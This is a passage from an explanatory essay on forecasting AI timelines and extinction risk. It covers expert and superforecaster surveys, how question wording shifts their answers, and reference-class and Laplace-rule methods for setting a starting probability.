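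The groups were also uncertain about different things, so evidence that changed one group's views would often not change the other's. The concerned participants would learn most from whether great powers went to war and from questions about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The sceptics would learn most from whether new lethal technologies appeared or AI systems actually sought power in harmful ways. Some popular subjects of debate, such as AI's near-term economic effects, were poor cruxes for both groups.

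FRI did not ask how the cruxes were correlated, so nobody knows how much several surprising answers together would change people's views. Better questions may also exist. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 more candidate questions.

### Where the two groups agreed

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Their forecasts were also close when FRI asked about bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

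Karger takes this to mean that much of the disagreement is about timing. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, and the answers fit this view. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

But the thousand-year question both allowed more time and counted milder disasters, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from each change. A sceptic can think AI might make people miserable in 2600 without accepting that it might kill everyone in 2060.

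### The spread of timelines in 2026

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also seem to be decades apart, but differing definitions account for some of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May of this year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes much earlier dates. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports the dates Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave this spring.

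| Forecaster | Median date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 2050 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2047 | The same |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | "Automated Coder" |
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | "Automated Coder" |

LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An Automated Coder only has to replace one occupation. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project says in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, that its timelines have since become slightly shorter.

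The LEAP dates are also conditional. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and dated that agreement assuming it would happen. On that assumption, the chance of agreement is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 40% and 60%. So for the typical expert, agreement becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline date of 2050.

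Another LEAP question allows a closer comparison with the AI Futures Project. FRI asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. A company probably wouldn't dismiss its engineers for a system that fails at one in five of these tasks, so LEAP's respondents and the AI Futures Project do disagree about software. But they seem to differ by years, and the two-decade gap in the table comes largely from comparing a forecast for one occupation with a forecast for all occupations.

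The two LEAP groups are also in the opposite order from the XPT, where superforecasters expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and experts in 2046, according to Hadshar's summary. The later survey used a different definition and different people, so the reversal need not mean that anyone changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows named individuals because a group's forecast can change just because its membership does. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for instance, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

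LEAP does have one measure of how the same people's views changed over time. In mid-2025 and again this spring, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved in nine months with no organised debate. It was small to begin with and concerned AI's importance, not its danger, but the superforecasters moved towards the experts, which they had not done in the XPT.

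### Why the two sides differ

The experts may disagree because some of them know things the others do not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. Ignorance could explain this pattern, but so could self-selection, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put in more hours than their opponents and could restate the opposing arguments, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain most of the gap of almost 20 percentage points between the two groups.

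Different starting assumptions explain the disagreement better. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates for one threat tended to give higher estimates for others, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is and has little to do with AI. Values seem to matter less. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, finds that the guests mostly disagree about causes and predictions, not morals.

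Disagreement about when AGI will arrive accounts for only part of the gap. After the XPT, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question covered human extinction from any cause.

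How the experts and superforecasters were selected affects their forecasts. The tournament's organisers advertised on a forum for effective altruists with a notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that asked people to register by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Many people who work on AI risk chose the field because they thought the risk was high, so a panel of them will probably give higher figures than AI researchers in general. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, and those in the tournament may have influenced one another.

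Some forecasters with good records give higher figures. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion of the results, objected that many excellent forecasters are far more worried, and named Samotsvety, a team with a strong record. In January 2023 Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Three months earlier the XPT's superforecasters had given 1%. Samotsvety used a different definition, and ChatGPT had come out in between, but neither seems enough to explain a thirtyfold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the XPT questions that have resolved.

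A group may be right however its members were selected. A specialist may have gone into AI safety because the arguments for it are good, and a superforecaster may doubt those arguments because most predictions of upheaval fail. Selection still makes agreement among 30 specialists weaker evidence than the same agreement among 30 people chosen at random who then studied the subject.

Some participants may also have understood the questions differently. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. He counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his figure should be higher than one for extinction alone. But both sides in the adversarial collaboration worked from the same written definition, and their estimates still ended up about 170-fold apart. Different readings may better explain why the two sides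 agreed about powerful AI. They gave similar odds to AI outperforming people in 95% of domains, but Karger suspects they may have pictured systems of quite different strength.

### What disagreement proves

The concerned group's median of 20% is 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%. If there was a best estimate of the risk in 2023, given everything that people could have known, then at least one of the two medians was wrong by a factor of at least √167, or about 13. For the XPT's medians of 3% and 0.38%, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.8. The disagreement alone proves nothing stronger. One group may have been almost exactly right, and the other group's refusal to agree is only modest evidence against it.

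Waiting for the outcome would not help much. Imagine someone in 2023 who thinks each group in the collaboration equally likely to be right, and who lives to 2100 without a catastrophe. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group 80%, so the chance that the sceptics were right rises only to

0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.8) = 56%.

People who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree that it matters. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When FRI asked people in the XPT how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

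The spread makes it hard to report a single figure. If every sceptic among the 22 people in the collaboration gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant, the joint median would lie halfway between the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant. It would depend on those two people's estimates and would not reflect how the other 20 differed within their camps. It would also depend on whom FRI happened to invite, since one more sceptic would have lowered it to the most worried sceptic's figure, and one more concerned participant would have raised it to the figure of the least worried person in that group.

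The ordinary average of the sceptics' median (0.12%) and the concerned group's (20%) is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining probabilities that differ by large factors, is about 1.5%. The 10% figure is the right probability for someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be correct. It would be a mistake to report it as what experts believe, because it is half the concerned group's median and more than 80 times the sceptics'.

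## How much do answers change with the wording?

A group's forecast can change with the wording of a question even if nobody in the group changes their mind. Researchers can measure this framing effect by randomly assigning people to different wordings. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, built this test into its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024.

### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

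For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the group offered everyone $50 after a pilot comparing paid and unpaid invitations.

Few respondents saw the same set of questions. The survey software sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, often choosing at random between several versions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, though some critics thought the smaller numbers of answers meant that most people had skipped the questions.

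People worried about AI may have been keener to take part, although the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". To check, AI Impacts looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so an excess of worried respondents probably does not explain that figure.

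AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used for the survey.

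### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts asked respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked half of them how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance within 20 years could answer consistently by writing "20 years" in the first version or "50%" in the second.

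The half who gave years put a 50% chance at 2040, 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The survey's headline date of 2047 combines answers to both versions of the question. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to the three points each respondent supplied, then averaged the curves for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. About half the curves came from each version, so the date falls between the two versions' results. If AI Impacts had used only one version, it would have reported 2040 or 2057, and readers would not have known about the other date.

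Curve-fitting may account for part of the gap. Suppose someone expects a 10% chance in each decade that machines will reach this level, if they haven't already. This person would answer 10% for 10 years, 19% for 20 years and 34% for 40 years. Their curve reaches 50% only after 66 years, a date they never stated and might reject. People asked for years name the 50% date themselves. Respondents may also avoid high probabilities in one version and distant dates in the other, which would produce a gap in the direction that AI Impacts found.

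Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, as long as the questions stay the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a combined forecast of 37 years. A year later, even the version of the question that produced later dates gave only 34. Among people asked for years, the fall was too large to be explained by chance, so the researchers did come to expect this milestone sooner. But the combined date moved by 13 years, less than the 17-year gap between the two versions, so anyone comparing surveys that used different versions could mistake a change of wording for a change of opinion.

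### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked separately when machines would be able to do all occupations better and more cheaply than people. In every survey, the answer has been more than 50 years later than the answer about all tasks.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
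| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This is odd because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and respondents were told in both to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

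Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to some differences between the questions. One is that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought disruption quite likely. For example, if they gave machines an 80% chance of doing every task by 2116 without such disruption, they would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevented it at 37.5% to bring the overall chance down to 50%.

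The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question about all occupations, AI Impacts asked for forecasts about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and to estimate when it would. Someone who has just thought about such an occupation has a reason to give a late date for all occupations. The people asked about tasks had no such prompt and may have pictured typical tasks. If so, the later date reflects more careful thought, though the exercise could also have made people focus too much on one job that is hard to automate.

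Some respondents may also think an occupation is more than the sum of its tasks. AI Impacts could test the first two explanations by giving random groups the same instruction and warm-up questions before asking about tasks or occupations.

In a third method, AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 for every task and well below the 93 for every occupation. But 19 years is the time for a typical area to reach human level, and the last area would take longer.

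Readers can easily miss the later date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, presents 2047 as the finding of the 2023 survey and mentions full automation only when discussing the limitations of surveys.

### The chance of extinction

The 2023 survey also included four differently worded questions that covered the worst outcomes. Nearly everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence and one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

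| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 3.2-point difference between the two means. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the researchers' answers to the first question. If answers to the second were equally spread out, the standard error of the difference would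 be about 1.1 points. A specific cause may be easier to imagine than AI advances in general.

The median doubled, which makes this effect look larger than it is. The share of people who answered 10% or higher rose only from 47% to 51%, but that moved the median from 5% to 10% because few people chose a number in between.

The hundred-year limit makes little difference to the answers. A lower figure is reasonable with the limit, since some of the risk may come later, and the 1.8-point gap between the means could also be due to chance.

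The last row is harder to reconcile with the others. AI Impacts told respondents to assume for this question that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should raise the risk if it has any effect. "Extremely bad" effects could also include disasters short of extinction. Yet the mean was little more than half that of the first question. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and assigning some probability to the other four probably left less for the last.

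These differences are much smaller than the disagreement among people who saw the same wording. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts argues that its main finding holds for every wording, since the median is always at least 5%. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that AI researchers see no danger, but it is less useful to an official weighing the costs and benefits of a law, because the expected harm more than doubles if they use the highest mean instead of the lowest.

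In the December 2024 survey, the median answer to the first question was 10%, up from 5%. One chart shows that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes that chart as evidence that the field cannot agree on anything. The median again exaggerates the change, because across the three extinction questions together, the share giving at least 10% rose from roughly 47% in 2023 to 51%.

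### Percentages and odds

FRI found a far larger effect in an experiment with members of the public. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when FRI asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Before asking for odds, FRI gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

The first answer, a 5% chance of extinction, is 750,000 times the second, a chance of 1 in 15 million. In a world of eight billion people, the first means 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

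Most people have probably never thought of a number for this question, so they have to make one up on the spot. On a scale from 0 to 100, a low whole number is a natural way to say that something is unlikely. "1 in a million" may seem just as natural to someone who has just read about lightning. Among people asked for odds, the median estimate for extinction was 1 in 15 million, one-fiftieth of the chance of being killed by lightning. They might have thought that comparison was about right without having any view on what 1 in 15 million means.

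FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which mattered more. A fuller experiment would ask for both percentages and odds, each with and without the examples. It could also vary the examples, since common causes of death, such as heart disease, might have led people to give much higher odds.

This result could undermine the AI Impacts surveys, which asked for percentages. AI Impacts doubts that it does, because researchers who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as a tiny number rounded up. This argument addresses rounding, but some people may still have used 5% to mean "unlikely but worrying".

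AI Impacts also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the social impact of such machines give similar or slightly higher figures than those who have not. If careful thought led people to tiny probabilities, the first group's figures should be lower. This argument is weaker, because self-selection could produce the same pattern. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one experiment with this result, and that nobody has shown that the odds are more accurate than the percentages.

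The experiment is weak evidence about trained forecasters. The XPT's superforecasters were clearly willing to use numbers well below 1%, and they spend much of their time turning vague beliefs into probabilities. But they may have had little practice with very small probabilities, since IARPA's tournament avoided them. Being good with numbers also doesn't fully protect people from wording effects. AI researchers use probabilities in their work, yet their forecasts doubled from 17 years to 34 when AI Impacts asked for probabilities instead of years.

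### The LEAP scenarios

Wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. In November 2025 FRI published the first results from LEAP, its expert panel, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, which FRI called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer without human help. FRI reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

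Critics writing online objected that respondents could not answer "none of these". The slow scenario included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow". The label may also have suggested that this was the least progress anyone could reasonably expect.

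Connacher Murphy, one of the paper's authors, replied that the question was which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. Murphy added that FRI had not designed the question to capture extreme possibilities and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer. But Murphy agreed that the paper should have included the words "best matching" when it gave the results.

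The critics then found a bigger problem. FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was.

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, they expect 80% of the panel to say so, and if it is not, they expect 10% to say so anyway. The average vote they expect is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

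This is the best answer if FRI scores the question by squared error, as it planned to. If FRI used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 10%, the vote this person thinks most likely. A respondent who misread the question would give 20%. Someone else might answer 24% because they feel sure progress will be moderate and that 24% of the panel will misjudge it.

FRI asked about votes because in 2030 it will be able to count them and reward the panellists who predicted them best, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. It also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. Asking about votes has the same drawback as reciprocal scoring.

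FRI accepted the criticism and corrected the paper by early December. The paper now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction may make little difference. If 80% of the panel would choose the right scenario and 10% would choose each of the others, expected votes of 23%, 49% and 28% for rapid, moderate and slow correspond to probabilities of about 19%, 56% and 26%. This calculation assumes that everyone answered the question FRI asked. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it, and readers cannot tell from the published average how many others did the same.

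### What survey designers can do

Survey designers can show different wordings to randomly assigned groups, as AI Impacts does, and report each group's answers separately. This requires a larger sample, because each wording gets only part of it. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A calculation like this cannot show how much the wording matters if everyone sees the same wording. FRI says it is now testing for framing effects in LEAP.

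AI Impacts also asks people to take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means. A few such interviews might have shown FRI that respondents were confusing votes with probabilities.

For very small risks, the form could show each percentage next to the equivalent odds, so that someone who enters 5% also sees "1 in 20". It could also list reference events, from fairly common to extremely rare. Respondents could then notice that they rated extinction thousands of times likelier than being killed by lightning, and decide whether they meant that. These events would still influence their answers, so the designers should test more than one list.

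Publishing the exact text of each question lets other people find mistakes, as the critics of LEAP did, and lets researchers reuse the question. Kauk put AI Impacts' first extinction question, word for word, to 241 large language models, whose median answer was 10%. The match with the survey was still not exact, because Kauk also asked the models for a range and a likely cause in the same message.

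Small changes to a question make comparisons much harder. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% when AI researchers were asked a similar question in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and replaced free answers with ranges. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk and answered more than two years later, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

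None of these remedies shows which wording gives the right answer. The 2047 date averages the answers from two formats, which is accurate only if their errors cancel out. Logic can show that answers are inconsistent, as with tasks and occupations, but not which one to reject. A survey could show people the curve that their answers imply and let them revise it, which would make each person's answers consistent but not necessarily correct. Researchers can check which format better predicted some of the nearer milestones in the AI Impacts surveys, now that their dates have passed, but that format may not be better for questions about extinction.

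## Can past events or a model supply a starting probability?

AI researchers gave different dates for differently worded questions, and nobody could say which group was right. A record of similar past events would help, as it helps insurers, but none exists. Forecasters have tried to compensate by counting events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI, or by building models that break a catastrophe into steps. The numbers from both methods depend mostly on choices that the evidence does not settle.

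### One event, many classes

A car insurer could group a 22-year-old woman with all drivers in her city, with drivers under 25, or with people who own the same model of car. Each of these reference classes has a different accident rate, and the records don't show which rate applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class makes its members more like her but leaves fewer of them. The narrowest class contains only her, so its accident rate will be either 0% or 100%.

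The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency doesn't avoid the problem. A forecaster still has to decide which facts about the driver to consider, and the probability depends on that choice.

The problem is minor for insurers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for setting premiums.

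Even an event that looks unique can belong to broader classes of events whose frequencies suggest a starting probability. In 2015 many people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could treat "Grexit" as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. If these classes had frequencies of 30%, 10% and 3% (the figures are invented), a forecaster would have a reason to start somewhere in that range rather than at 90%, and could then adjust for the state of the Greek banks. Tetlock defends the same approach for surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

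### From 0.01% to 25%

Animal species are one possible reference class for estimating the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction this century. If a typical species lasts about a million years, its chance of dying out in a given century is about 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

Economic revolutions are another possible class. Farming and industry each changed how most people lived, as advanced AI might, and neither led to extinction. Dividing zero extinctions by two revolutions gives a risk of 0%, but two cases are far too few to justify that. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such situations. If an outcome has occurred s times in n trials, the chance that it occurs in the next one is

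(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. Under the rule, someone who knows no astronomy and has seen the sun rise three days in a row should put the chance of a fourth sunrise at 80%, not 100%. By the same rule, if neither of two past revolutions ended in extinction, the chance that the next one will is 25%.

This is 2,500 times the figure from species lifetimes. One figure is for a century and the other for a revolution, but that explains little of the gap if the AI revolution happens this century.

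Laplace's rule amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the outcome occurred and one in which it did not. The 25% therefore comes from one extinction in four revolutions, but two of those revolutions, including the one that ended in extinction, are imaginary. The result also depends on which events people count as comparable.

| Class | Extinctions | Chance next time, by Laplace's rule |
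|---|---|---|
| The industrial revolution alone | 0 in 1 | 33% |
| Farming and industry | 0 in 2 | 25% |
| Ten major technologies, such as printing and electricity | 0 in 10 | 8% |
| A hundred lesser inventions | 0 in 100 | 1% |

No technology has yet wiped out humanity, and every row reflects that fact. Nobody could have observed anything else, because extinction would have left no one to record it. The record of animal species doesn't have this problem, but hardly any of those species died out because of something they had built.

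Even a very large class of past events may not help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extrapolates from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths made attacks rarer by a constant factor. If the trend held up to attacks that killed everyone, the chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion.

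titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends it by another seven. A slight downward bend would make the answer at least 1,000 times smaller. The slope of the line also varied over the period, with an exponent between 1.5 and 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

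### Counting the years without AGI

Laplace's rule can also give a date for AGI. Tom Davidson tried this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field of AI. Since then this person has learned only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failure in all 16 years to the end of 2036 is

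65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then.

Davidson thinks this is too high. In 1956, the rule would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts, even when the facts about AI are the same. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

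He therefore lets the forecaster choose four things: when serious research began, what counts as a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower that probability. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/N, and the other choices match Laplace's, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

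1 / (N + n).

The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is then 16 / (N + 79). Laplace's rule sets N at 2. Davidson's central value is 300, which gives 4%, and his preferred range of 100 to 1,000 gives probabilities from 9% down to 1.5%.

He had to return to reference classes to choose N, so the reference class problem affects that choice too. One class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop, for which he lists 11 past advances that took a median of 75 years. He calls his arguments from such classes fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by at least a factor of three.

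He also defined a trial in two other ways, as a fixed percentage increase in either the total years researchers had spent on AI or the computing power used for the largest AI systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so many trials would take place before 2036. His central estimate rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researchers' time and 15% with computing power. After weighting the three versions by intuition and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

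*Grokking semi-informative priors*, an explanation of the method by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, describes each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. A reader of the version on the discussion site LessWrong, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that research does not really consist of such trials, but sees the model as a way of spreading probability over the amounts of effort AGI might take. He also tested a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its estimate for the next year was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

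A more serious limitation is that the isolated forecaster knows so little. By the end of 2025, five more years had passed without AGI. With N at 300, that lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 11/379, or 2.9%. But during 2026 the median date on Metaculus's stricter AGI question moved from 2033 to 2030. Davidson intended his figure as a starting point for people to update with evidence about how close AI was to human abilities. There is now so much of that evidence that the starting point matters much less.

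### The case against any number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no such starting probability for extinction caused by AI. Their spectrum runs from coin tosses, where the past is a highly reliable guide, through car accidents to events like Grexit, and they place extinction from AI far beyond Grexit. Others have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

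A forecaster without a reference class can sometimes use a theory instead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, so he can calculate the odds without studying past burglaries. Astronomers can likewise use physics to estimate asteroid risk. AI forecasters have no such theory, because their uncertainties concern technological progress and governance. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these forecasts are guesses, which governments can't use to justify costly restrictions.

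Asteroid risk, like AI risk, depends partly on what people do. titotal points out that scientists can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit Earth, but not whether people would manage to deflect it. Astronomers can still set an upper limit, since the risk of an asteroid catastrophe can't exceed the chance that a large enough asteroid is on course for Earth. Nobody has a comparable limit for AI.

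### What defenders of forecasting reply

A product manager at Metaculus replied that people who call a risk "negligible" are already making a forecast, and Karger has made a similar argument. The record on nuclear escalation is also sparse, with one war in which a country used nuclear weapons and several close calls, but governments still have to judge how likely escalation is.

The manager's best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021. The community forecast was 34% four days later, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. Forecasters can evidently give useful probabilities without an agreed reference class. But they could watch Russian troops gathering near the border, and many had practised on other questions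 about governments and wars, while nobody has had such practice with extinction.

The same reply includes an imaginary sceptic who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. The example supports using numbers, because nobody could have spotted the mistake if the sceptic had written "very unlikely, but I would worry more after a big cyberattack".

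The blogger Scott Alexander has defended made-up statistics more generally, and titotal illustrates Alexander's argument with the population of Tanzania. People who have never looked it up still know that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and a guess uses that knowledge. titotal replies that the guess will probably be poor, though common sense narrows the population to a range of about five orders of magnitude. The probability of an unprecedented catastrophe could be almost arbitrarily small, so a guess about it can be wrong by much more.

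Guesses made in ignorance may also be too high. In another of titotal's examples, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Laplace's rule can also give too high a number, because it starts every unknown risk at 50%.

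People can sometimes give a usable probability without a good reference class. There is no reference class for Vladimir Putin dying after slipping on a banana peel next year, but everyone can safely say that it is extremely unlikely. A good reference class would, however, give people who disagree a way to settle on a number. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 25% can each point to past events, and neither can show that the other has chosen the wrong ones. They can still use their own figures to check that their beliefs are consistent and to work out what would change their minds, but nobody else should treat either figure as a measurement.

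### Carlsmith's six steps

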